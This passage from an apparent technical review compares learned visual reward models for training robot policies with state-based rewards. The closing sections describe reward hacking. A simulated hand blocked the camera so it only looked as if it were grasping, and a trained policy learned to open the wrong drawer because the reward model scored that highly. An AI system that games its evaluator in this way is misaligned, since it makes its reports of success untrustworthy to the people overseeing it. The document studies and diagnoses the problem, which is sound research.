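These differences don't show how much a new viewpoint harms accuracy. The training and test sets contain different instructions but share laboratories, robots and cameras. The subsets also differ from one another in almost every way. The camera is on the robot in five subsets and separate from it in 17. GPT-5's average error is 1.07 on the five and 0.72 on the 17, while RoboReward 8B's is 0.69 and 0.65. GPT-5's gap may be due to the cameras, but it may also be due to the tasks.

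GPT-5 mini's second place also needs careful interpretation, because the model helped to write and filter the labels, and the human checkers saw its reasons for each score. But it also beat GPT-5 on RoboArena, where people gave the scores, so its part in the labelling probably doesn't explain its whole lead.

The ranking dates from January 2026, and the newest models in it came out in late 2025, so it is a poor guide to current general-purpose models. The tests of incomplete camera views by Liang, Lin and colleagues included a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, but used different videos and a different measure.

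### How Robometer learns from comparisons

A failed execution has no obvious progress label. If a robot lifts a marker, drops it and reaches for it again, elapsed time clearly does not measure progress, and labelling each frame by hand takes a lot of work. Judging that the attempt was worse than a successful one is much easier. Liang and colleagues' model, Robometer, therefore learns from such comparisons as well as from progress labels.

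In training, the model receives an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames so that length doesn't give the answer away. It estimates the probability p that the better video is the better one, and the comparison loss is −log p. A confident correct answer with p = 0.9 costs 0.11, and an undecided one with p = 0.5 costs 0.69. The training adds this to a loss for progress and a loss for detecting success. The pairs come from three sources:

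- a success and a failure at the same task, or two attempts with different scores
- a recording of the instructed task and one of another task, which gets a progress label of 0
- a demonstration and a rewound or reversed version of it

In half of the pairs whose recordings show different tasks, both come from the same dataset, so that the model can't choose the right video by recognising the laboratory.

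The training collection, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 entries but fewer separate executions, because one execution can count several times if it has several camera views or described sub-tasks. From one source, 34,098 long recordings became 216,911 entries. About 140,000 entries come from collections that mix successes with failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated.

Liang and colleagues tested the models on new recordings from three universities, with varied camera angles and some robots absent from RBM-1M. The table gives the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time in successful executions, a measure similar to process alignment. It also gives Kendall's τ for ranking failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at the same task.

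| Model | Training data | Correlation with time | Ranking (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | RoboReward's 45,000 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | RoboReward's 45,000 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer | RoboReward's 45,000 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer, progress labels only | RBM-1M without failures | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Robometer, with comparisons | RBM-1M without failures | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Robometer, full version | RBM-1M | 0.94 | 0.64 |
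| ReWiND | RBM-1M | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Training on the large collection with progress labels alone produced an almost perfect correlation with time but a weak ranking, the same pattern Xu and colleagues found with five demonstrations. Adding comparisons raised the ranking score τ from 0.31 to 0.54, and adding failed recordings raised it to 0.64. Robometer did better with comparisons and 45,000 examples than with progress labels alone and more than 20 times as many examples.

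ReWiND's result shows that data can't make up for an unsuitable network. Liang and colleagues enlarged ReWiND to 500 million parameters and trained it with Robometer's progress and comparison losses, but its ranking on the new recordings was no better than random. Robometer starts from a pre-trained vision-language model eight times as large, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of pre-training from that of size.

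A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of training on failures. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on 1,709 successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and tested it on tasks it had not seen. The ranking score was 0.63 with progress labels, 0.74 with comparisons, and 0.92 after they added 1,929 failures. They made these failures by replaying demonstrations with random errors in the robot's actions. Part of the gain may be due to similarity between the training and test failures, which came from the same simulator.

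The recordings from the three universities mix new scenes, robots, tasks and cameras, so they don't isolate the effect of viewpoint. In the seventeen-camera test by Tu and colleagues, described earlier, Robometer's error was high from every angle and varied little between them.

### Does the training objective matter?

Reward models with different training objectives usually differ in their data and networks too. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) varied only the objective. They fine-tuned the same vision-language model, SigLIP2, with six objectives on 132 Meta-World demonstrations filmed from three cameras, then tested the resulting models on three tasks left out of training: pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door.

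The simplest objective was a triplet loss. It takes an earlier and a later frame from a demonstration and computes

L = max(0, S_early − S_late + α)

where S is the similarity between a frame and the instruction, and α is the lead that the later frame should have. Suppose α = 0.1. If the similarities are 0.30 and 0.34, the loss is 0.06, and it reaches zero once the later frame leads by 0.1.

The model trained with the triplet loss picked the moment with the higher state-based reward in 68.9 per cent of pairs from random or imperfect executions. The objective of R3M, an earlier model, combines two losses and scored 66.4 per cent, while LIV's combines three and scored 52.1 per cent. Agreement with time order in expert executions averaged 0.63 for the triplet loss, 0.61 for R3M and 0.34 for LIV. The triplet loss's lead over R3M is too small to mean much, especially as it did not score highest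 on every task. Every objective scored poorly on time order when the robot had to open the door.

Roy and colleagues suggest that much of the progress credited to elaborate objectives may come from data and network design. Their results make this plausible, but their experiment kept the data and the network fixed, so it can't measure what either contributes. Robometer's results show large effects from both the network and the objective. When Liang and colleagues scored the two videos separately instead of together, the ranking score fell from 0.64 to 0.33.

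Roy and colleagues also report that, on the button task, one objective's agreement with time order was 0.27 from one camera and 0.78 from another. This shows that randomly switching between cameras during training does not guarantee equal accuracy from each. It does not test an unfamiliar viewpoint, because all three cameras had appeared in training.

### The case for recording failures

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that reward models for robots need far more data on bad behaviour, including the dangerous and clumsy attempts that laboratories usually discard. A model trained mostly on successes learns which images accompany progress, but not which details would make people reject an attempt.

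Three models were tested on RoboArena: ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine, and GVL, which prompts a general-purpose model (here GPT-5) to estimate progress. A model's score was the share of pairs of executions that it ranked in the same order as people did, so guessing gives 0.5. The three models scored between 0.72 and 0.77 on picking and placing, in the low to mid 0.60s on reorienting objects and pouring, and between 0.52 and 0.62 on using tools.

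In one recording, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some beside the plate, while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. In another, the instruction was to put down a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, and all three models still gave high rewards.

Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to GVL's prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions hardly helped. Adding images of real failures improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. The hardest tasks, pouring and tool use, improved only when the examples also included a reward for every moment of the failed attempt, and the gain was about 10 per cent. GVL had produced those rewards itself, and the researchers kept the versions that agreed with human preferences. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains may not carry over to tasks that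 have no failure examples.

One objection is that the models lack information, such as contact forces, rather than training examples of failure. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged the same behaviour accurately without measuring forces. This reply is weaker for events outside the camera's view, because RoboArena's evaluators ran trials on physical robots and may have seen things that were not recorded.

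Tian and colleagues argue that having a model report when it is uncertain is not enough, because successes alone can't reveal how often it mistakes a failure for a success. The same reasoning applies to moved objects. A recording in which the gripper travels to the cube's usual place and closes on nothing contradicts any rule based on the arm's path, while another thousand successes with the cube in that place would not. Tian and colleagues did not test this, because their data mix many scenes and tasks, with no deliberate changes to object or camera positions.

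### Training real robots

Lee and colleagues compared rewards from RoboReward 8B with rewards from a person. They started with a WidowX arm policy that rarely succeeded and used reinforcement learning to improve it on two tasks, in scenes new to the reward model. The table gives the number of successes in 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
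| None (starting policy) | 1 | 2 |
| Person | 15 | 18 |
| RoboReward 8B | 10 | 16 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 2 | 9 |

RoboReward clearly improved the robot's performance in both scenes. The robot did worse than it did with rewards from a person, but with only 20 trials, the difference could be due to chance. The comparison is also uneven, because the person only marked success or failure, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5.

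Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model that Google DeepMind trained partly on robot data, made basic mistakes. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. When the researchers asked it to describe the failed attempt, it described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model filled in what usually happens in such an action instead of following what did happen.

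Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with RoboReward 4B on a Franka arm, starting from a policy that succeeded in 20 per cent of trials. Training with Robometer raised success to 85 per cent on a one-stage task and 70 per cent on a two-stage task. With RoboReward, success reached 55 per cent on the one-stage task and stayed at 20 per cent on the two-stage task, partly because RoboReward often gave top scores when the robot had picked up the wrong object. The experiment also put RoboReward at a disadvantage by using its scores throughout each attempt to guide the robot and decide when to stop. Lee and colleagues had designed it to score finished episodes.

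## How do learned visual rewards compare with state-based rewards in training?

The real-robot trials of RoboReward and Robometer compared learned rewards with one another and with a person's judgement, but not with a state-based reward. Simulated tasks allow that comparison.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A policy's success depends on more than its reward. A policy that reads object coordinates has an easier task than one that reads small images, and more training usually helps. A fair comparison of rewards therefore gives every policy the same inputs, learning algorithm, number of training steps and sparse success signal, as well as the same exploration bonus, if any.

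Yang and colleagues tested RARM on four Meta-World tasks and five household tasks from LIBERO. They trained every policy with the same algorithm for a million steps, over five random seeds, on a learned reward plus the success signal. But all the baselines they name are also learned rewards, so the test can't show how far any learned reward falls short of a state-based one.

Measuring that shortfall takes two reference points. Suppose policies reach a success rate of S₀ with the sparse signal alone and S₁ when a dense state-based reward is added. A learned reward that brings them to L has captured this fraction of the possible gain:

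(L − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀)

With invented rates of S₀ = 40%, S₁ = 90% and L = 65%, the fraction is one half. A negative value means the learned reward made performance worse.

The formula treats the state-based reward as an upper bound. This is the usual assumption in simulation, because the simulator supplies the exact distances that a visual model has to infer. But it is only a convention, since researchers judge a policy by whether it completes the task, and a dense state-based reward is one person's guess at what will guide the policy there.

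### Adding a learned reward to the success signal

Li and colleagues trained policies on 12 Meta-World and four ManiSkill tasks. Every policy received only images and used the same algorithm, DrQ-v2, with a budget of three million frames per task. At each step the robot received

R = λ·r_learned + r_success + μ·r_explore

where r_explore is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar scenes, and λ and μ are weights. The baseline sets λ to zero. The benchmark reward in this formula is the sparse success signal, so the study has S₀ but not S₁. It tests whether a learned reward improves on success feedback, and leaves open whether it matches a dense state-based reward.

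| Learned reward added | Meta-World: final success | Meta-World: tasks ending at 80% or more | ManiSkill: final success | ManiSkill: tasks ending at 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 6 of 12 | 74.6% | 2 of 4 |
| ReWiND | 65.2% | 4 of 12 | 55.0% | 0 of 4 |
| VIPER | 39.9% | 4 of 12 | 40.9% | 1 of 4 |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 1 of 12 | 30.8% | 0 of 4 |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 11 of 12 | 87.5% | 4 of 4 |

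VIPER and Diffusion Reward lowered average success on both benchmarks. ReWiND raised the Meta-World average, but fewer tasks ended above 80 per cent, so it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. DiTaR also sped up learning. Its policies needed on average 24 per cent of the Meta-World budget to reach 80 per cent success, compared with 68 per cent for the baseline. These averages count a task that never reached 80 per cent success as using 100 per cent of the budget.

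Each ManiSkill average covers only four tasks, so one complete failure can lower it by up to 25 points. A single task could therefore account for ReWiND's deficit of 19.6 points, but not for Diffusion Reward's 43.8. None of the runs changed the camera or the lighting, so the losses occurred in the scenes for which the researchers had trained the reward models.

On a real Franka arm, Li and colleagues scored the same 150 demonstrations of three tasks with each reward model, then trained policies only on those recordings. In 30 trials per reward model, the policies succeeded 25 times with DiTaR, 13 with ReWiND, 8 with Diffusion Reward and 5 with VIPER. A policy that copied the demonstrations would have been a useful baseline, since it needs no reward.

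### How an added reward can do harm

An added reward can change which behaviour pays best. Suppose the success signal pays 1 for every step in which the task is complete. Let a be the learned score of the completed scene and b the score for hovering just short of it. Finishing pays more per step only if

1 + λa > λb, or λ(b − a) < 1

Li and colleagues normalised the learned scores, so a and b are in standard deviations. If a model scores hovering 2 standard deviations higher than finishing and λ is 0.95, the left side is 1.9 and the robot does better by hovering. If λ is 0.05, the left side is 0.1 and the robot does better by finishing.

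The researchers set λ to 0.05 on ten of the Meta-World tasks and two of the ManiSkill tasks. On these tasks, a model would have to score hovering more than 20 standard deviations higher. This is possible because the standard deviation is calculated from videos prepared before training, and the robot's own attempts can look very different.

On these tasks, harm is more likely to arise before the first success, when r_success is still zero and only the learned score and the exploration bonus guide the robot. If the score rewards a motionless arm, as VIPER's once did, the robot may never reach a success that would correct it.

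A learned reward and an exploration bonus can also interfere with each other. Huang and colleagues, who introduced Diffusion Reward, found that combining VIPER's reward with an exploration bonus worked worse than using the bonus alone. They suspect that VIPER's log-probabilities, which vary greatly in size, outweighed the bonus. Standardizing them helped, especially on two tasks. They switched the bonus off in a task where a robotic hand turns a pen, because seeking novelty could make the hand drop the pen.

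Training also depends on whether the reward is the model's score or the change in that score. VIPER and Diffusion Reward give a score at every step, so a robot can keep accumulating reward by staying in a scene that resembles expert footage. DiTaR rates from 0 to 1 how well the motion fits its learned task dynamics, and its reward is the current rating minus the rating from four steps earlier. As in potential-based shaping, these differences largely cancel over an episode, so the robot gains little by staying in such a scene. When Li and colleagues used the rating itself as the reward, policies learned more slowly on three of the four tasks whose results they describe.

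Changing DiTaR's representation made a larger difference. DiTaR's encoder learns to recover from video the information that the written instruction would otherwise supply. With an encoder that only learned to reconstruct video, success on Meta-World fell from 94.3 to 67.2 per cent, close to ReWiND's 65.2. That encoder probably trained on the same broad collection of videos, and if so, the collection alone doesn't explain DiTaR's lead over ReWiND.

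Other studies disagree about the size and even the direction of these effects. In their own tests, Huang and colleagues found that Diffusion Reward improved on the best competing method by 38 per cent on Meta-World. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran Diffusion Reward for *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* and got mixed results. It raised success on Meta-World's reaching task from 25 to 60 per cent. On a task where a robotic hand opens a door, it lowered success from 60 per cent to 0, although Huang and colleagues had reported a clear gain there. The results evidently depend heavily on the implementation and the weights, so a poor result in another group's rerun is only moderate evidence against a method.

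### Can a visual reward beat the state-based one?

In the door task, the 60 per cent success rate came from a dense state-based reward. Success rose to 90 per cent when the same study added its own visual reward, GenReward, which compares the robot's recent video with a generated video of the task and estimates how likely the robot is to reach a goal image. On Meta-World's shelf-placing task, with a different algorithm, adding GenReward to the dense reward raised the average episode return from 154 to 814. A state-based reward can therefore leave room for improvement even when its inputs are exact.

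Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, replaced the dense reward altogether. Their model looks at two frames u and v of a T-frame demonstration and predicts the signed distance

d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

which is positive when the second frame comes later and negative when it comes earlier. The robot's reward at each step is the predicted distance between its last two frames, plus a bonus for success. The researchers trained the model on 100 successful videos for each of ten Meta-World tasks, without any labels from the state. After 200,000 steps, its policies outperformed those trained on Meta-World's dense reward on nine tasks, over eight runs each.

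Liu and colleagues suggest that the hand-written rewards give too little information about progress before the gripper touches the object. The number of training steps is another possible reason. According to McLean and colleagues, the designers of Meta-World's newer rewards aimed to let a common algorithm, PPO, learn each task in 20 million steps. Liu and colleagues used a different algorithm and a hundredth as many steps.

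The success bonus complicates the comparison further. It was worth ten times the largest learned reward in the first 100 attempts, and the policies trained on the dense reward apparently received no separate bonus. Without the bonus, TimeRewarder's policies never succeeded within the 200,000 steps. The result shows that a time-based visual reward plus a success signal can beat a particular hand-written formula, but it doesn't show that images are better than coordinates in general.

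The results also depended on starting positions. The researchers widened the range for both the robot and the objects, because Meta-World's default range is narrow enough for a method to match the robot's images to a demonstration by appearance. With the wider range, two methods that match whole executions to demonstrations performed poorly. A learned reward can therefore look competitive simply because object positions vary little in the benchmark.

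### Teaching an image model the state-based reward

A model can learn to reproduce the state-based reward instead of inferring progress from time. *Rewarding DINO* does this for 24 simulated tasks. Its training data include expert behaviour and random motion, and the simulator computes the true reward at every step. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers kept about 169,000 steps and 810,000 images.

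The model receives two images. One comes from a camera on the gripper, whose position varies randomly during training, and the other from one of several cameras around the scene. A pretrained vision network, DINOv3, and a text model turn the images and the instruction into vectors, and only a small network on top of them learns. It compares two steps of the same task. If the step with the higher true reward gets the score s₊ and the other gets s₋, the loss is

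log(1 + exp(−(s₊ − s₋)/2))

The loss is 0.31 for a correct lead of 2, 0.69 for a tie and 1.31 for an incorrect lead of 2. The model therefore learns the order of the rewards but not their scale, which differs between tasks.

The same difference gives a confidence estimate. After fitting one constant c on recordings with known rewards, the researchers take

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)/c))

as the probability that the first state is better. These probabilities were off by 4.3 percentage points on average, and a more flexible adjustment cut this to 0.1. Both figures come from the same kinds of recordings as the fit. They don't establish that confidence drops when an arm blocks the camera, which is where a robot would need it most.

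On new recordings of the training tasks, the model ordered more than 80 per cent of pairs correctly when their rewards differed by 6 to 70 per cent of the full range. The researchers chose the best camera pair and wording for each task, so this figure doesn't measure robustness to viewpoint. Rewording the instruction lowered accuracy by only 0.002.

The model had learned to score opening a drawer, but it did much worse on closing one, a variant it had never seen. Its pairwise accuracy there was 0.51, where guessing gives 0.5, compared with 0.93 on the familiar tasks. This is partly because the true reward for closing the drawer is nearly always zero during random motion, which gives the model little to match. On expert executions, where the reward does change, Kendall's τ was 0.72, down from 0.94.

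The researchers also trained the model on simulated images of a cube-picking task and applied it to recordings from a real arm. They present plausible reward curves and argue that the model can't be relying on individual pixels. But the real recordings all show expert executions, with no true reward to compare against. A shortcut based on the arm's pose could produce similar curves.

To test the rewards in policy training, the researchers trained PPO on eight of the training tasks for up to a million steps. The policies received the object's coordinates as input, so any weakness in interpreting images affected only the reward. The researchers compared three rewards: the sparse signal, the true dense reward, and the sparse signal with the model's score as the potential φ in the shaping formula introduced earlier. PPO solved some tasks, such as closing a window, with the sparse signal alone.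 Most required either the dense reward or the learned shaping, and PPO did not solve the assembly task with any of the three.

This is good evidence that an image model can provide much of the guidance of a state-based reward, at least on familiar tasks and scenes. The comparison with the dense reward is less exact because one policy received a shaped reward and the other an unshaped one. An additional run with the true reward as φ would have isolated the image model's errors.

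The researchers warn that reward shaping is no longer guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the potential φ depends on an image, since an image shows only part of the state. This warning may be too strict for their setup. If the cameras stay mounted the same way, the state determines the image, so the shaping terms still cancel over an episode. Two states that look identical get the same potential, which makes the guidance less useful but doesn't change which policy is best.

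### A reward predictor that outlasted its policy

Unlike the policy tests above, *Adapting Image-based RL Policies via Predicted Rewards* (Wang, Fang and Hager, 2024) changes the scene's appearance after the reward model has learned. In its method, Predicted Reward Fine-tuning, a second network learns to predict the true reward from the image and the action while the policy trains in the original scene. This network is trained by minimising the squared error and then frozen. The policy then trains further in the changed scene, using the predicted rewards in place of the true ones.

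Most of their tasks come from a set of simulated control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a two-legged figure walk. The table gives the average episode reward after they replaced the plain background with a distracting video. The original policy had already trained on images blended with random photographs. The middle column gives the results for a method that adapts the policy to the new scene without any reward.

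| Task | Original policy | Adapted without reward | Adapted with predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance pole | 303 | 254 | 860 |
| Swing pole up | 376 | 181 | 510 |
| Spin object with finger | 151 | 97 | 193 |
| Stand | 849 | 769 | 904 |
| Walk | 377 | 541 | 560 |
| Run | 171 | 174 | 154 |

Practice in the new scene alone doesn't explain the gains, since the reward-free method lowered the score on four tasks. Each task had four runs and the results varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

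In other tests, the researchers changed the background, colours and camera pose together, at five levels of severity. Fine-tuning helped most at the second-highest level, where it raised the average reward by about 70 per cent. At the highest level, the predictions became less accurate and the benefit shrank. Wang and colleagues warn that under still larger shifts, wrong predictions could leave a policy worse than it was before fine-tuning.

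They give two reasons why a reward predictor can remain useful when a policy fails. A policy that misreads one image takes a wrong action, which leads to a less familiar scene and further mistakes. An error in the reward doesn't set off such a chain by itself. Many errors are also harmless. In their walking example, the predictions under the shift roughly followed

r̂ = kr + b, with k > 0

so they were compressed and displaced but still rose with the true reward. In episodes of fixed length, such a change leaves the best policy the same, just as it did in the earlier example where a new camera view halved every score.

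The only manipulation task required a real UR5 arm to reach a red disc on a table after training in simulation. Fine-tuning raised success from 13 to 17 out of 25 episodes (52 to 68 per cent). That difference could easily be due to chance, and the task did not involve grasping or moving objects.

### Do state-derived labels explain the difference?

Predicted Reward Fine-tuning held up under the kind of shift that badly affected ReWiND's scores. It learned from true rewards, while ReWiND learned from elapsed time, but the methods also differ in several other ways, so the difference in training labels may not explain the result.

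| Method | Source of the training signal | Behaviour in the training data | Appearance shift during policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | Elapsed time | Successes, some rewound | None in Li and colleagues' tests |
| TimeRewarder | Elapsed time | Successes | None in the main test |
| DiTaR | Video and instructions | Robot task videos | None |
| Rewarding DINO | Order of state-based rewards | Expert and random motion | None |
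| Predicted Reward Fine-tuning | Values of state-based rewards | Everything the policy tried while learning | Background, colour, camera, real robot |

TimeRewarder and DiTaR show that a visual reward can train good policies in familiar scenes without state-based labels. Under a shift, the predictor in the last row had two further advantages. Its training data included many kinds of failure by the policy it rewarded, and it was only used to improve a policy that could already do the task. In the tests by Li and colleagues, ReWiND had to train policies that could not yet do the task.

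On a smooth, successful demonstration, state-derived labels may be nearly the same as labels based on elapsed time. In the earlier invented example they were identical, so a model trained on state-derived labels could still learn the gripper-column shortcut. The labels differ when the gripper passes the moved cube, because the gap between them then shows the failure, while elapsed time provides no sensible label for it.

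Time-based labels and Rewarding DINO's score can also differ during a successful attempt. In an expert recording of drawer closing, the arm first moves away from the drawer to get into position. Time-based labels mark this movement as progress, but Rewarding DINO's score falls.

State-derived labels are therefore most valuable when the data include failures and detours, which they score without human annotators. None of these studies ran the experiment needed to separate the effect of the label type from the effect of including failures. It would require four reward models, trained on time-based or state-based labels, with and without failures in the data. People could label the failures in the time-based version. Each model would then be used to train new policies with the objects and the camera moved.

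### The limits of rewards computed from the state

Such labels have the same faults as the formula that produces them. McLean and colleagues report that Meta-World's first reward prescribed a sequence of motions: open the gripper above the object, descend, close, rise high enough to clear any wall, move over the goal and descend again. The designers adapted it to other tasks by deleting steps. On some tasks, a policy could optimise the resulting reward without reaching a high success rate.

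The replacement reward required 50 mostly separate formulas, one for each task. The designers intended it for PPO, and when PPO failed to learn a task well enough, they could add conditions to that task's formula until it did. PPO now reaches about 90 per cent success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks after 20 million steps.

The effect of the reward formula also depends on the learning algorithm. PaCo, a method for learning many tasks with partly shared parameters, succeeded 26.2 per cent of the time on ten tasks with the older rewards and 73.6 per cent with the newer ones. For MAML, an algorithm that learns to adapt quickly to new tasks, McLean and colleagues found no statistical difference between the two. A state-based reward that provides a useful upper bound for one algorithm may therefore provide a poor one for another.

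On a real robot, a state-based reward also depends on measuring the state. Markers or a tracking system can locate an object, but their errors go directly into the reward formula. For example, the grasping bonus in Meta-World's older pick-and-place reward has a 2 cm limit on the distance between the gripper and the object. If the true distance is 1 cm and the tracker is off by 1.5 cm along the same line, the formula may receive 2.5 cm and give no bonus even though the gripper is in the right place.

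A state-based reward also depends on vision if the tracker uses a camera, so a blocked view or an unfamiliar object can cause errors in the estimated positions. Engineers can still check these estimates separately from the formula that scores them.

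## What does a policy learn from a visual reward that misjudges objects?

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to a grasp. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the hand trained on the model's scores. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand placed itself between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object.

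*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the judges saw the scene from a single viewpoint. From there, a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it, just as the gripper at 1 m seemed to touch the cube at 1.1 m earlier. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. More clips of the original scene would probably not have helped, because a model that predicted the judges' choices perfectly would have reproduced their mistake.

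Dharna and colleagues class this as reward hacking, in which a policy finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. A test on fixed recordings counts each error only as often as it occurs in them. Training changes that frequency, because the policy learns to repeat behaviour that scores well, even when the score is wrong. Suppose the recordings show random motions, and 1 in 100 blocks the camera in a way that looks like a grasp. A reward model that misjudges only those motions is 99 per cent accurate on the recordings, but the policy can learn to block the camera every time.

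### When the reward rises and success does not

A low score for a success weakens the learning signal, while a high score for a failure can reinforce the wrong behaviour. In Lee and colleagues' towel task, for example, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a failed attempt that ended with the toy monkey still held above the towel.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a policy with a reward that gave such false positives in a Meta-World task where the robot had to pick up a nut and fit it over a peg. The only reward was a yes-or-no success label from Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model that often labeled the attempt a success while the robot was still picking up the nut. Over five runs, the predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

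Their remedy leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its instruction. A second model sees a demonstration, the current wording and examples of wrong verdicts, and then proposes a new wording. The search keeps the proposal if it increases

(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of successes accepted)

In a task where the robot moves a can, the reward model with the original wording accepted every success but also 26.1 per cent of the unfinished clips, for a score of 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. With the final wording, it accepted no unfinished clips and 68.8 per cent of successes, for a score of about 1.007. A wording that rejected everything would score 1, so the researchers repeated the search from several starting points to avoid settling on one.

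Policies trained with the new wordings did better in simulation. On a real Franka arm putting a lid on a pot, success was about 20 per cent higher than with the original wording after around 100 attempts. The zero false positives are limited evidence because they were measured on clips of the same three demonstrations that guided the search. The clips also all showed successful executions, so the test included no attempts on the wrong object.

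The search can also fit an instruction's wording to one view of the scene. One instruction described a blue stick as red, which Gumbsch and colleagues attribute to visual artefacts near the gripper. They warn that the wording may overfit its few demonstrations if the visual conditions later change.

### A drawer task in which success rises too

The failure on the nut task is easy to detect because success stays at zero. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports one that is harder to detect. A simulated robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. An attempt is a wrong-object failure if the task fails and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. The researchers read these outcomes from the simulator's state, which the reward models do not see.

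The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2 per cent of 512 test executions and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The researchers then trained it on different rewards, using the same learning algorithm and 5,040 attempts in each run. The completion reward in the table is how far the middle drawer actually opened, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. The changes are in percentage points.

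| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B's score | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Completion, from the state | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer training raised the success rate from 17 to 27 per cent. But for each additional success, it also produced about one more execution that opened the wrong drawer, an increase that the success rate alone does not show. The small increase in these failures under the completion reward is within the margin of error. The rate of wrong-object failures was 9.2 points higher after Robometer training than after completion training (95 per cent interval, ±3.8 points). After three more runs with each reward, the difference over all eight was 8.3 points.

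Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward's top scores for wrong-object attempts ended those attempts early and reinforced the mistake. Their own model had the same fault. Their published method penalises the robot for every step, adds predicted progress to the reward, and ends the attempt once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer executions, Luo and colleagues found that the model's predicted probability passed 0.6 in 89 per cent of wrong-object failures but only 73 per cent of successes. In these 300-step executions, it passed 0.6 about 60 steps earlier on average in the failures, so the robot received a smaller total step penalty for opening the wrong drawer.

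The effect was smaller for a second starting policy, trained on another drawer layout. Robometer training raised its success by 8.4 points and its wrong-object failures by 3.8, while a state-based completion reward raised success by 13.3 and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6. This policy is a less clean starting point because it had already trained on both learned rewards. The researchers compared its executions one by one before and after training. Across five runs, 302 executions changed from other failures to successes, and 189 from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 changed from success to wrong-object failure, and 50 changed in the opposite direction. Training had mostly replaced executions that achieved little with executions that opened one drawer or the other.

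The researchers also ran policies from the first starting point on a real Franka arm, without further training. The arm stood in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. Each row covers 120 trials, and the rows for the trained policies combine three training runs.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
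| Trained on completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained policies differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25 points. The size of the effect on hardware is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear. The trials show that the learned habit carries over to a real robot, but because the policies were trained entirely in simulation, they do not test what a policy would learn from Robometer's scores of real images.

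### How overall accuracy hid the fault

AUROC, a common measure of a reward model's accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the first starting policy's executions, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 across all failures but 0.539 against wrong-object failures alone, barely better than guessing.

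Let S stand for successes, W for wrong-object failures, N for other failures and F for all failures. The overall figure is then a weighted average:

A(S,F) = λ·A(S,W) + (1 − λ)·A(S,N), where λ = |W| / (|W| + |N|)

There were 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so λ = 72/424 = 0.17. Robometer separated successes from the other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, so

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

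The overall AUROC mainly measures how well Robometer identifies attempts in which little happened. It would have been 0.76 even if every wrong-object failure had scored above every success, and 0.93 if all those failures had scored below every success.

For the second starting policy and the policies trained from it, Robometer scored wrong-object failures above successes more often than not. The AUROC for separating successes from these failures was 0.372 over 20,992 executions, although the overall AUROC was 0.813. In 13 of the 16 highest-scoring executions, the robot opened the wrong drawer.

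### Which outcomes become more common

Robometer gave wrong-object failures slightly lower scores than successes for the first starting policy, yet training still made them more common. A short derivation explains why. Treat the initial policy π₀ and the trained policy π as probability distributions over whole executions τ. A standard model of limited training is that it maximises

E_π[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

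The first term is the average reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new policy has moved from the initial one, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best policy under this objective is

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β)

so executions with higher rewards gain probability at the expense of the rest. When optimisation is weak, β is large and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Summing over all executions with outcome c, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

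p(c) ≈ p₀(c)·[1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β]

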